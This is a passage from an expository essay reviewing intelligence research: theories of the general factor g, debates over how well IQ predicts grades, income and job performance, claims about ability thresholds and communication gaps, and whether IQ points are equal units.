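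Two studies provide direct evidence for this kind of help. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (Kievit et al., 2017) followed people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom were tested twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who started with better reasoning gained more vocabulary. A mutualist model fitted these changes better than one based on a general factor. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) found the same in 227 children aged 6 to 8. Both studies were observational, so something else might have driven both kinds of growth.

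The main difficulty for mutualism is its prediction that abilities become more correlated as children grow. Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey (2025), in *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g*, followed 17,979 American children from kindergarten to fifth grade and found no clear rise in the loadings on g. Other results are mixed. Blum and Holling (2017), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, pooled 408 studies and found that correlations between tests do increase with age. Abilities might also strengthen one another mostly before kindergarten, which would leave little further rise to detect after that.

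**Process overlap theory** is a modern theory similar to Thomson's model. Its proponents write in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* that no single process is necessary for every item on every test. On this account, tests correlate because many of them share general processes, such as holding attention on a goal, though they also use processes specific to words or shapes. The general processes act as bottlenecks, whereas Thomson's processes add up. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* explains that strength in one general process cannot make up for weakness in another.

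In a simple illustration, a problem has three steps that each require a different general process. One person has a 95 percent chance of completing each of the first two steps and a 30 percent chance of completing the third, and so solves the problem 27 percent of the time. Another has a 73 percent chance at each step, which is the same average, and solves it 39 percent of the time. A single weak process can therefore lower a person's scores on many different tests.

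An experiment in *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* fits this account. People did worse on a hard pattern test when a second task occupied their control of attention, but not when it occupied their short-term storage of words or images. But the theory is hard to refute because it does not specify exactly which general processes are involved.

Older objections to Thomson's model are also relevant to it. The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck pointed out that some very narrow tests have high loadings, although they should draw on few processes. They also noted that scores for repeating digits forwards and backwards often correlate only modestly, although the tasks obviously overlap. Bottlenecks may answer the first objection, since a narrow test could still depend on a process that limits performance on other tests.

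More than one of these accounts can be partly true. Under all of them, someone with a high IQ tends to do well on a wide range of tests, so which is right matters little for ranking people. It matters more for other kinds of mind, because if human abilities go together as a result of how children develop or the limits of human attention, we have no reason to expect the same abilities to go together in a mind that developed differently or has other limits.

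### Whether g is a thing

The biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981) that psychologists had reified g, mistaking an abstraction for a thing. He noted that his age, the population of Mexico, the price of Swiss cheese and the weight of his pet turtle had all risen over the same ten years, so they would correlate strongly even though they had no common cause. He also argued that several separate factors, such as verbal and spatial ability, could describe test scores just as well as g plus some smaller factors, so the mathematics gives no reason to believe in g.

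The hierarchy partly answers the second argument. The separate factors fit the data best when psychologists allow them to correlate, and a general factor then reappears above them. But this only shows that g is a good description, and Shalizi argues that factor analysis can only provide descriptions. He analysed ten attributes of different car models and found that the leading factor was essentially size, which went with more weight, a longer body and a bigger engine. Size is a useful summary of a car, but it isn't something inside the car that causes the engine to be bigger.

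He also had a computer make up positive correlations among five imaginary tests a thousand times, and a single factor accounted for 47 percent of the variation on average. The 40 to 60 percent found in real test batteries is therefore no evidence of a common cause beyond the positive correlations themselves.

Shalizi also argues that the field's reasoning is circular. Psychologists accept a new task as an intelligence test only if it correlates with the old ones, and then cite the correlations as support for g. The philosopher Akbay, in *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, contrasts this with the history of the thermometer. Early thermometers responded to pressure as well as temperature, and physicists improved them by learning what temperature was, while psychologists improved intelligence tests without learning comparably more about what intelligence is.

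The blogger Dalliard replies in *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* that if test makers had created the positive manifold by selecting tasks, batteries that ignored g and aimed at several independent abilities should have many zero or negative correlations. Psychologists have built such batteries, and the correlations were still positive. This is a good answer to the charge that test makers manufactured the pattern, but it doesn't show that a single cause produces it, because Thomson's model also makes every correlation positive.

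Tredoux replies to Thomson that any process that can add to the score on any test is already a small piece of general ability, so Thomson's model divides g into pieces without getting rid of it. Tredoux adds that if it is wrong to treat one unobserved factor as real, it is hardly better to do so with thousands. This is a fair point about what to call these processes, but the difference between one capacity and thousands of unrelated ones would still matter to anyone trying to raise people's intelligence, because improving a single capacity would improve everything, while improving one process in ten thousand would have almost no effect.

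The psychologist Humphreys (1994) stands between the two camps. He accepts that tests estimate where a person stands on a general factor, but calls that factor a mathematical dimension and "not a causal entity". The evidence so far supports his position but little beyond it.

Psychologists calculate g from differences between people, and *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* notes that g theory then treats it as something at work within each person. If everyone had the same abilities, there would be no correlations and no g, although people could reason as well as they do now. So g among humans describes how they differ from one another, and it would not reflect anything that all humans share and chimpanzees lack.

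### Exceptional scorers

Spearman noticed that test scores correlated less strongly among ordinary schoolchildren than among children with special educational needs. If correlations keep weakening as ability rises, a single number summarises ability less well for high scorers, whose scores attract the most attention. Psychologists call this idea Spearman's law of diminishing returns.

Most of the large analyses support the idea that mental abilities are less closely related in more able people. Blum and Holling found lower correlations between tests and lower loadings on the general factor in more able groups, in studies spanning a century. In Bardach and colleagues' sample of children, 26 of 34 estimates were in the same direction, though most were small. *The contribution of general intelligence to cognitive performance across the lifespan* (2025), which examines 4,129 people from the German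 norm samples of the Wechsler tests, reports the same pattern at every age, most strongly in young adults.

*General Intelligence Contributions to Cognitive Performance Across Ability Levels and Age* pools 29 German samples with 42,207 children and adolescents, and estimates the effect at −0.046. On the simplest reading, a test's loading falls by about 0.05 for each standard deviation of ability. If a test's loading is 0.70 for people of average ability, it would be about 0.56 for people three standard deviations higher, and g's share of the variation in scores would fall from 49 to 31 percent. This assumes that the decline continues at the same rate, and few people in any sample are that able.

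Some findings cast doubt on the law. *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection* notes that only a little over half of the studies in an earlier review directly confirmed it. *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood* (Arden and Plomin, 2007) tested British twins at ages 7, 9 and 10. The first component was always stronger in the less able half, but the difference was mostly too small to rule out chance.

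The pattern could also arise from bad testing conditions. A person who is ill or bored does worse on every subtest, which strengthens the correlations among low scorers. Sorjonen and Melin (*Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, 2020) simulated this and found that it could produce the pattern even when g was equally important for everyone.

The effect is probably real but modest. It gives another reason, besides measurement error and low ceilings, to be careful with very high scores. *Why a single IQ score may not capture your true brainpower* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the German Wechsler researchers want error margins that depend on a person's age and ability. Scores on separate abilities are also more informative for someone with an exceptional IQ. On the SAT, an American college entrance exam, a student with 800 in mathematics and 600 in the verbal part has the same 1,400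 total as a student with the reverse scores, but quite different strengths.

### What the tests leave out

IQ tests cover only some of what people admire in a capable mind. *Giftedness identification and cognitive, physiological and psychological characteristics of gifted children* summarises the theory of the educational psychologist Joseph Renzulli, who held that giftedness requires creativity and commitment to a task as well as above-average ability. An IQ score misses more when these other qualities correlate only weakly with it.

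Overall, rational judgement correlates fairly closely with IQ. The psychologist Keith Stanovich argued in his 2009 book *What Intelligence Tests Miss* that intelligent people often hold unfounded beliefs and make poor decisions, and that IQ tests don't measure this tendency. In 2016 he and two colleagues published a long test of rational thinking, with problems about probability, evidence and common biases. Its total score correlated at about 0.7 with a test of cognitive ability, not much below the 0.8 correlation between two different IQ tests. But some parts of rationality are nearly independent of intelligence. For example, people with high IQ scores are about as likely as anyone else to judge evidence more favourably when it supports their own side.

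The link with creativity is weaker. Researchers usually measure creativity with divergent-thinking tasks, such as listing unusual uses for a brick. A 2021 meta-analysis by Gerwig and colleagues put the average correlation between intelligence and performance on these tasks at about 0.25. Some overlap is expected because, as *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests* points out, the content of the tasks is plainly cognitive. It is less clear how well they reflect the ability to write a great novel, so the correlation between intelligence and creative achievement could be quite different.

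Expertise depends heavily on practice and knowledge. A 2016 meta-analysis by Burgoyne and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.24 between reasoning ability and chess skill, but only about 0.14 among players with official rankings. The second figure is lower partly because people who do badly at chess tend to give it up before they earn a ranking. Knowledge may make up for lower general ability in some subjects. Bardach and colleagues found signs of this in science, where g made less difference to the scores of children with stronger science skills. But most earlier studies, mainly of adults, found that knowledge and ability each help without one replacing the other.

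Persistence has almost no connection with IQ. When Angela Duckworth and colleagues introduced a questionnaire in 2007 to measure grit, which they defined as perseverance and passion for long-term goals, they found no positive relationship between grit and IQ. Scores on broader conscientiousness questionnaires also have close to zero correlation with intelligence. People may not describe their own persistence accurately, but if these results are roughly right, people with IQs of 145 are about as likely to give up easily as anyone else.

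## What a difference in IQ predicts about two people

A high IQ score improves someone's chances of doing well at school or work but doesn't guarantee it, because IQ is almost unrelated to persistence and only modestly related to expertise. Researchers usually report how much it improves those chances as a correlation, which we have to convert into odds to compare two people.

### School, education and income

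Binet designed his tasks to identify children who would struggle at school, and school grades are still among the outcomes that IQ predicts best. Across 240 samples with 105,185 participants, the correlation between intelligence test scores and grades is 0.54, after corrections for measurement error and for samples whose scores vary less than the population's. A 2018 meta-analysis by Kriegbaum, Becker and Spinath, summarised by TALE Africa, gives a lower average correlation of 0.44 from 74 studies with 80,145 people. In the same studies, motivation correlated at 0.27 with school achievement.

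Strenze (2007) pooled 59 samples with 84,828 people and found a correlation of 0.56 between intelligence and years of education. The studies tested people's intelligence first and measured their success later. The link exists partly because universities choose students by admission exams that closely resemble IQ tests. Strenze also found that IQ did not predict success much better than school grades or parents' social and economic position did.

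The link with income is weaker, at about 0.2 in Strenze's analysis. A Macmillan textbook gives a correlation of 0.30 from a study by Jay Zagorsky, who followed 7,403 Americans for 25 years. The link also varies with age. Stewart-Williams, in *Why Two People with the Same IQ Can End Up Living Very Different Lives*, describes data in which general intelligence barely predicts earnings in people's late teens and early twenties, presumably because many future high earners are still studying.

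### The dispute over job performance

For decades, the standard figure for the correlation between ability test scores and job performance was 0.51. The psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published it in a 1998 summary, drawing on Hunter's earlier analysis of studies by the US Employment Service. The service had given workers in hundreds of jobs a set of ability tests, the General Aptitude Test Battery, and collected ratings from their supervisors. For jobs of medium complexity, test scores and ratings correlated at only 0.28, which Hunter raised to 0.51 with two corrections.

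The first correction is for unreliable ratings, since two supervisors often disagree about the same worker. Hunter assumed a reliability of 0.60, which raises the correlation from 0.28 to 0.36 (0.28/√0.60).

The second is for range restriction, which also lowered the correlation among the Scots who came back for testing at 90. If a firm hires only people with high scores, its employees differ less in ability than its applicants did, and the correlation among them is too low. To correct for this, we need to know how many times larger the standard deviation of scores is among applicants than among employees. If that ratio is U and the correlation among employees is r, then:

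corrected correlation = U × r / √(1 + r² × (U² − 1))

Hunter had no data on applicants, so he pooled the workers from all the jobs and treated them as the applicants for each job. This gave a U of about 1.5, which raises 0.36 to about 0.50, close to the published figure. Hunter, Schmidt and Le later argued that even this correction was too small and that earlier estimates were about 25 percent too low.

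Sackett, Zhang and colleagues made the main challenge in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2021). They pointed out that employers in these studies had not used the test to hire anyone, so hiring could have narrowed the range of scores only indirectly. If a firm hires the top half of its applicants by test score, the standard deviation of scores falls to 60 percent of what it was. If it hires the top half by an interview that correlates at 0.5 with the test, the standard deviation falls only to 92 percent. For U to be 1.5, nearly all the firms would have to have hired by some method that correlated at 0.8 or more with the test, and they considered this implausible. They dropped the second correction, added later Employment Service studies and two meta-analyses from Europe, and got 0.31.

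*Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) disputed the decision not to correct for range restriction. Other critics objected that Sackett and colleagues had reasoned about how much restriction to expect, even though the test's manual gives the actual standard deviation for every sample. In *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"* (2023), Sackett and colleagues used a newer set of Employment Service studies, with about 38,000 people, to estimate that scores varied only 6 percent more among applicants than among employees, compared with Hunter's estimate of 50 percent.

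That comparison is slightly unfair to Hunter. The newer estimate includes a 10 percent reduction because the applicants for one job vary less than the whole workforce, and the same reduction would lower Hunter's 50 percent to 35. *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria* (Salgado and Moscoso, 2019) reanalyzes the reports behind Hunter's figure, and its results imply about 16 percent after the reduction. Putting 6, 16 and 35 percent into the formula raises 0.31 to 0.33, 0.35 and 0.40, so with this formula even a generous correction for range restriction gives a result below the old figure.

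Some of the remaining difference comes from the choice of jobs. The 0.51 is for jobs of medium complexity, while the 0.31 covers jobs of all kinds. *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* objects that Sackett and colleagues did not take complexity into account, and this objection has some merit. Salgado and Moscoso cite Hunter's estimates as 0.56 for highly complex jobs, 0.50 for medium ones and 0.39 for simple ones.

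A better objection, made by Cucina and Hayes in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, is that the supervisors who rate performance often don't see how well people do the core tasks of their jobs, and are influenced by office politics. In older studies that Cucina and Hayes reanalysed, ability correlated 0.49 with hands-on tests of job tasks but only 0.27 with supervisors' ratings, without correction for range restriction. They also note that reasoning ability correlates 0.27 with how well people shoot a handgun at a stationary target. They call it a paradox that this is higher than the correlation with performance in a whole job, which is 0.23 in the latest estimate they cite. Sackett and colleagues accept that their estimate applies only to supervisors' ratings of overall performance. A supervisor may be rating helpfulness and punctuality as well as skill,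 which is reasonable for many purposes.

More recent studies give even lower figures. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), which Sackett co-wrote, pools 153 samples from this century, totalling 40,740 people. The correlation with job performance is 0.16 before corrections and 0.22 after. Critics suspected that many of these studies came from people promoting rival tests, but Sackett and colleagues found no sign of this bias in a preliminary check.

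*A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability* (Steel and Fariborzi, 2024) offers an explanation for the decline. It analysed 649 correlations from four periods and found that applicants for the same job have become more alike in ability because employers increasingly require degrees. At the extremes, the share of variation in performance that ability accounts for fell from 42.3 to 2.6 percent, or from a correlation of 0.65 to one of 0.16. If this explanation is right, ability may be as useful at work as before, but people who differ a lot in ability now seldom apply for the same job. A correlation among applicants would then understate the difference in performance between two people picked at random.

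Six of the critics published another defence of cognitive testing in 2025 (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, *In defence of cognitive ability testing*), so the argument continues. On present evidence, 0.31 is a reasonable estimate for supervisors' ratings, though it may be too high for today's applicants. About 0.5 is reasonable for skill at the tasks themselves.

### From a correlation to odds

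Suppose two people do the same job, one with an IQ of 100 and the other with 115, and the correlation between IQ and performance is 0.31. The second person's IQ is one standard deviation higher, so we expect their performance to be 0.31 standard deviations higher. But people with the same IQ vary a lot in performance, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.31²) = 0.951. The difference in performance between the two people therefore has an expected value of 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.951 × √2 = 1.345.

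The person with the higher IQ does better whenever that difference is above zero. Zero is 0.31/1.345 = 0.23 standard deviations below the expected difference, and on the normal curve 59 percent of cases are above that point. In general, for a gap of d standard deviations in IQ and a correlation of r:

chance that the higher scorer does better = share of the normal curve below r × d / √(2 × (1 − r²))

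| Outcome and correlation | 15 points apart | 30 points apart | 45 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job ratings, studies from this century (0.22) | 56% | 63% | 68% |
| Job ratings, revised estimate (0.31) | 59% | 68% | 76% |
| Job ratings, older estimate (0.51) | 66% | 80% | 90% |
| School grades (0.54) | 67% | 82% | 91% |
| Years of education (0.56) | 68% | 83% | 92% |

Guessing that the colleague with the higher IQ has the better job ratings is not much more reliable than a coin toss when the gap is 15 points. Even with a 45-point gap, such as between 85 and 130, the guess is wrong about one time in four. At a correlation of 0.31 between IQ and ratings, the gap would have to be 83 points for the higher scorer to do better nine times out of ten. For school grades, a 45-point gap is enough for the higher scorer to do better that often.

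The same weak correlation matters more to an employer who hires thousands of people, since small advantages add up. It also matters more for rare achievements. Suppose an achievement requires performance three standard deviations above average, and performance correlates with IQ at 0.31. About 1 person in 1,250 with an IQ of 100 would manage it, 1 in 160 with an IQ of 130, and 1 in 68 with an IQ of 145. Nearly everyone with an IQ of 145 would still fail, but the chance of success would be more than twice that at 130 and about 18 times that at 100.

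These calculations assume that each extra point of IQ helps as much as the last. Many people instead think that points above about 120 make no difference.

### Whether extra ability stops mattering

Much of the doubt comes from Terman's work. In the 1920s he selected about 1,500 Californian schoolchildren, most with IQs of at least 140, and he and his successors followed them for the rest of their lives. As a group they did very well. But when Terman compared the most and least successful men among them, the successful ones had scored only a few points higher as children. None of the children selected won a Nobel Prize, but two boys the project had tested and rejected, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, later won the prize in physics.

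This is much weaker evidence for a threshold than it looks, because of range restriction. On the normal curve, the IQs of people above 140 have a standard deviation of only 4.3 points. A correlation of 0.31 in the whole population would shrink to 0.09 in such a group, even if each extra point helped just as much there. Terman's quotients were more spread out, but he would still have had trouble seeing an effect of IQ among children he had chosen for their high IQs. The two physicists are weak evidence too, because about 23 people have IQs between 120 and 140 for every one above 140. We should expect many prize-winners to come from the larger group even if each member of the smaller group has a better chance.

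In 1971, the psychologist Julian Stanley began the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which gave children the mathematics part of a college entrance exam at about 12 or 13. This made it easier to distinguish among very able children. Decades later, those in the top quarter of the most able 1 percent had earned more doctorates and patents, and published more research, than those in the bottom quarter of that 1 percent. An effect of ability should be hard to detect in such a narrow group, which makes the finding more impressive.

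The exam measured mathematical reasoning rather than IQ, and many of the outcomes were in science and engineering, where mathematics is especially useful. The children also learned their scores, and the top scorers may have received more encouragement. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that extra ability stops helping above an IQ of 120, or even 135.

*Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (Brown, Wai and Chabris, 2021) avoided selection bias by using four representative samples from the United States and Britain, totalling 48,558 people. It compared ability in youth with later work, education, health and social life. Higher ability either helped by about the same amount across the whole range or made practically no difference, and almost none of the departures from a straight line were large enough to matter. The website Clearer Thinking found a similar pattern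 with its own test, where most correlations between IQ and other outcomes differed little between low, average and high scorers.

A representative sample contains few exceptional people. Among 48,558 people, we would expect about 1,100 with IQs above 130 but only 66 above 145. Brown and colleagues therefore have strong evidence against a threshold at 100 or 120, but much less evidence on whether an IQ of 160 is better than one of 145.

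The best evidence on the other side comes from *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023), which used test results from compulsory military service for 59,000 Swedish men. Average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year. Above that it stayed flat at about one standard deviation above the mean, an IQ of 115, and the top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than men who earned slightly less. According to Linköping University (2023), ability also didn't differ between prestigious occupations such as doctor, judge and member of parliament.

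The researchers sorted men by income and looked at their ability, so their results don't show that income stops rising with IQ above 115, though newspaper readers could easily conclude that. Testing that claim requires sorting people by ability and looking at their income, which can give a different result. If a few hundred men with ordinary test scores reached the top 1 percent by inheriting firms or making lucky investments, they would lower the average ability of top earners, but a man with an IQ of 130 might still earn more, on average, than one with an IQ of 115.

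Sorting men by income also makes a modest average ability likely among the top earners. If income and ability correlate at 0.3, men whose income is three standard deviations above the mean would average only 0.9 standard deviations above the mean in ability. This doesn't explain the plateau, because men two standard deviations above the mean in income would average 0.6. A straight-line relationship would therefore produce a rise of 4 or 5 IQ points between the two groups, and there was no rise in the Swedish data.

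So something other than ability probably decides who reaches the very top of the pay scale in Sweden, and the University of Amsterdam (2023) suggests luck and family background. The study covered only men, one country and cognitive skills, as the same announcement cautions. The pattern may not be general, since *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation* reports that the relationship between ability and earnings gets steeper near the top, whether one looks at the earnings of able people or the ability of high earners.

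The case for a threshold is weak. Extra ability keeps helping well into the top 1 percent, at least in fields that depend on it, though there is very little evidence beyond that.

### The claim that people 30 points apart can't communicate

According to a popular saying, two people whose IQs differ by more than about 30 points, or two standard deviations, cannot really communicate. If this were true, a gap in IQ would matter in a way that the correlations above cannot show, and such a gap might seem like the beginning of a difference in kind.

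The figure of 30 goes back to the American psychologist Leta Hollingworth, who studied exceptionally gifted children in the first half of the twentieth century. In a passage about which children become leaders among their classmates, quoted in a *Discover* article, she wrote that a leader should be "more intelligent but not too much more intelligent than those to be led". When the gap exceeded about 30 points, she wrote, a pattern of leadership would generally not form, or would break up. A later writer, Grady Towers, took this to imply a limit beyond which genuine communication becomes impossible. Hollingworth didn't claim that in the passage, and the *Discover* article rightly calls it a big leap.

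Hollingworth's IQ points also differed from today's, because the Stanford–Binet she used gave quotients at the time. Among ten-year-olds, a gap of 30 points meant three years of mental age, so a child with a quotient of 160 performed like a typical sixteen-year-old and one with 130 like a typical thirteen-year-old. Ten-year-olds plausibly don't want to follow someone who talks like a sixteen-year-old. But two adults with IQs of 100 and 130 differ in rank, and findings about schoolchildren don't show whether those adults can have a good conversation.

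The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton later developed a theory of how intelligence affects influence in a group. Roughly, people prefer a leader who is cleverer than they are, but they also have to understand what the leader is saying. The first favours a high IQ and the second a moderate one, so influence is greatest in between. Big Think's *Why highly intelligent people make the worst leaders* puts the best level at no more than 1.2 standard deviations (18 IQ points) above the group's mean. The model behind this prediction assumes that cleverer people are harder to follow, so the prediction isn't evidence for that assumption.

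Simonton helped to test the theory. *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) studied managers whose colleagues had rated their leadership, a sample of 379 mid-level managers in seven multinational companies, according to EHS Today. Ratings improved with IQ up to about 120 and then fell, and the British Psychological Society reports that the decline was clear beyond 128. The very intelligent managers used good leadership methods less, but they were no more likely to use harmful ones, such as leaving their staff to fend for themselves.

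If the managers' scores averaged 110 with a standard deviation of 12, only about 25 of the 379 would be above 128. The companies had also selected these managers. If companies promote people who are either very bright or very good with others, the brightest managers would tend to be worse with others than their fellow managers, even if the two qualities are unrelated in the population. Staff might rate them lower for that reason, even if they have no trouble understanding them.

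The University of Lausanne notes that the study's ratings by subordinates are also an indirect measure of what a manager achieves. It quotes Antonakis as expecting fewer problems for very intelligent leaders in strategic roles, where people will judge them mainly by results. Sackett told Scientific American that the wrong conclusion would be to avoid hiring leaders with high IQs.

Neither Hollingworth's remark nor the study of managers involved measuring how well two people understood each other. Any difficulty must also be fairly mild. The difference between two randomly chosen people's IQs has a standard deviation of 15 × √2 = 21 points, so about one pair in six is more than 30 points apart. If such people couldn't communicate, most of us would notice it every day, with neighbours, relatives and doctors. One person in such a pair may well be unable to explain some things, such as a mathematical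 proof, to the other in an afternoon. To find out how common that is, researchers would have to ask pairs of people with known scores to explain something to each other, and then check how much the listener had understood.

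## Whether IQ points are equal units

People often compare IQs to say how much more intelligent one person is than another, not just who will probably do better. They may claim that 130 is as far above 115 as 115 is above 100, or that someone with an IQ of 150 is 50% more intelligent than the average person. Whether such claims make sense depends on what kind of scale IQ is.

### Order, differences and ratios

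In 1946 the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens classified scales by what we can infer from their numbers. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers matters. A four-star hotel should be better than a three-star one, but the fourth star need not add as much comfort as the second.

On an interval scale, differences are meaningful too. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same size as the step from 20 to 30. But zero is just the point where water freezes, so 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 68 and 50, and the ratio drops from 2 to 1.36.

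A ratio scale has a zero that means "none". A six-kilogram dog weighs twice as much as a three-kilogram cat, and it still weighs twice as much in pounds. Temperature measured from absolute zero is also on a ratio scale, and by that measure 20 °C is only 3.5 percent hotter than 10 °C.

An IQ states a rank, so it is at least ordinal. The dispute is about whether it is anything more.

### Why an IQ of 160 is not 1.6 times an IQ of 100

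In an online discussion about how widely human minds differ, one participant compared people's capability by dividing their IQs by 100. By this method, someone four standard deviations above the mean, with an IQ of 160, would be 1.6 times as capable as the median person, and someone two standard deviations below it, with an IQ of 70, would be 0.7 times as capable. The same method would make the most intelligent person alive only about twice as capable as the average person, so the human range would look narrow.

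But the average is 100 only because test makers set it there. If they had chosen an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same two people would score 900 and 300, and the ratios would be 1.8 and 0.6. If they had set the average at 0, the ratios would be undefined. None of these choices would change anyone's rank or ability. An IQ of 0 would be a rank as far below the average as 200 is above it, not an absence of intelligence.

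People can mistake IQ scores for ratios of intelligence partly because Terman's quotient was a ratio. But it was a ratio of ages, which have a true zero, not abilities. A six-year-old is twice as old as a three-year-old, but few parents would say the older child is exactly twice as intelligent.

Arithmetic can be done on numbers even when the result is meaningless. *Measurement and Mind* (2024) retells a 1953 thought experiment by the statistician Frederic Lord, in which someone averages the numbers on football players' shirts. When others object that the numbers are only labels, a statistician replies that the calculation works the same way whatever the numbers stand for.

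### Equal steps that depend on the scoring

Dropping ratios still leaves differences. The step from 80 to 100 and the step from 100 to 120 are both 20 points, but we can make them unequal without changing anyone's rank. One way is to replace each IQ with e^(IQ/15), where e is about 2.718:

| IQ | Stretched score | Step from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 207 | |
| 100 | 786 | 579 |
| 120 | 2,981 | 2,195 |

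The upper step is now 3.8 times as large as the lower one. The formula −e^(−IQ/15) compresses the top of the scale instead, making the upper step about a quarter as large as the lower one. All three scales put people in the same order, so nobody could tell from the order alone which scale, if any, has the right spacing.

### Binet's hierarchy

Binet denied that he had measured intelligence because, he argued, intellectual qualities can't be laid on top of one another, as equal rods can be laid along a length and counted. He said his scale gave "a hierarchy among diverse intelligences". Terman underlined this phrase in his copy and wrote "meaning?" beside it.

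Michell (2012) tries to answer Terman's question in *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders*. He links the phrase to a French dispute of the time about whether psychologists could measure sensations. The mathematician Jules Tannery had objected that a stronger sensation of heat isn't just more of a weaker one, because at some point it begins to hurt. Sensations of heat therefore have an order, but the steps between them differ in quality, which Michell calls a heterogeneous order. He admits he has no direct evidence that Binet had Tannery in mind, but his interpretation fits the phrase.

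Immanuel Kant gave a clearer example. The concepts human, primate, mammal and vertebrate form an order, since each falls under the next. But the difference between humans and other primates is of another kind than the difference between primates and other mammals, so neither is larger, and they aren't equal. No instrument, however good, could measure an attribute whose levels differ in this way.

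Michell thinks mental abilities are like this. A mathematics test might have a question on addition, a harder one on fractions and a still harder one on equations. A child must learn different things to get from addition to fractions than to get from fractions to equations. On this view, saying which kinds of problem someone can solve is more informative than giving a number. A lesson that moves one child up a level may also do nothing for a child who is already there.

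This argument is less decisive than Michell makes it sound. He himself points out that ice, water and steam differ in quality although they lie along a single quantity, temperature. Fractions and equations could likewise require different skills while some underlying quantity, such as how much a child can keep in mind at once, determines which skills the child can learn. Michell answers that nobody has found a property of our thinking that contributes to performance on every intellectual task. That is a good reason to doubt that IQ points are equal units, but it doesn't prove that they aren't.

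Binet considered his classification equivalent to a measure for practical purposes, and Michell agrees that most decisions based on test scores require only the order of the scores. For example, a school can fill twenty places in a special class from a ranked list.

### The argument from the normal curve

Arthur Jensen argued that if ability is normally distributed in the population, then a scale on which scores are normally distributed must have equal units. The mathematics is correct, because stretching any part of the scale relative to the rest would change the shape of the curve.

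IQ scores can't show that ability follows the normal curve, because all the major tests fit the results of their norm samples to that curve, as Ruf (2003) explains in *Use of the SB5 in the Assessment of High Abilities*. Raw scores often look roughly normal without any fitting, but their shape depends on the mix of questions. For example, a test full of easy questions bunches scores near the top.

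A better reason to expect a normal curve is that height follows one fairly closely, and ability, like height, depends on many small influences from genes and upbringing. But such influences produce a normal curve only if their effects add together. Suppose there are twenty influences, each equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable, and each favourable one multiplies ability by 1.2. Someone with four more favourable influences than usual would have 2.07 times the usual ability, and someone with four fewer would have 0.48 times. The gap above the middle would be about twice the gap below it, and the curve would have a long tail on the right, as it does for incomes. We don't know whether influences on intelligence add or multiply, so the normal curve is a reasonable convention that doesn't establish whether IQ points are equal units.

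### Putting people and questions on one line

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch took a different approach, which does not rely on how ability is distributed. His model, published in 1960, gives each person an ability and each question a difficulty, and predicts the odds of a right answer. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 75 percent chance means odds of 3 to 1. The model is:

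logarithm of the odds of a right answer = person's ability − question's difficulty

When ability equals difficulty, the odds are even. Here is an invented example with two people and three questions:

| Question | Ben's chance | Ann's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% (3 to 1) | 90% (9 to 1) |
| Medium | 50% (1 to 1) | 75% (3 to 1) |
| Hard | 25% (1 to 3) | 50% (1 to 1) |

Ann's lead is 15 percentage points on the easy question and 25 on the others, but her odds are three times Ben's on every question. The natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10, so Ann's ability is 1.10 units higher than Ben's, whichever question we use to compare them. The steps between the questions are also 1.10 units each, so we can place people and questions on the same line.

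Some IQ tests report scores of this kind alongside the IQ. They are called change-sensitive scores in the fifth edition of the Stanford–Binet and W scores in the Woodcock–Johnson tests. On both scales, the average ten-year-old scores 500, and a gain of 10 points multiplies the odds of a right answer by 3, while a gain of 20 points multiplies them by 9.

Children of different ages can then be compared directly. According to Ruf, the average Stanford–Binet score rises from 460 at age four to 470 at five, 480 at about six, 490 at seven years and eight months, and 500 at ten. It doesn't reach 510 until sixteen. So a year of mental age, the unit in Terman's quotients, represents much less growth in a teenager than in a small child.

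An anonymous spreadsheet, *WJ-IV W_score functions*, fits simple formulas to the norms in the 2014 manual of the Woodcock–Johnson. The average W score is about 520 among adults, with a standard deviation of 10.5. For children from 5 to 17, the average is close to 547 − 473/age. *WJ V Technical Abstract* (LaForte, Dailey and McGrew, 2025) reports that a newer edition has norms from 5,837 people.

An adult with an IQ of 70 is two standard deviations below the adult average of 520. That puts them 21 points lower, at 499, which is about the average for a ten-year-old. An adult with an IQ of 130 is at 541. The 42 points between them are about twice the average gain from age ten to adulthood, and match the average gain from age five to nine. If the person with an IQ of 70 has a 10 percent chance of answering a question correctly, the person with an IQ of 130 has about a 92 percent chance. This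 is only a rough guide, because the overall score averages several tests.

The spreadsheet also describes W scores as a ratio scale, like temperature measured from absolute zero. This repeats the "1.6 times" mistake. The test makers chose 500 as the score for the average ten-year-old. If they had chosen 0, every difference would be the same but every ratio would change, so the adult average of 520 doesn't mean that adults are 4 percent more able than ten-year-olds.

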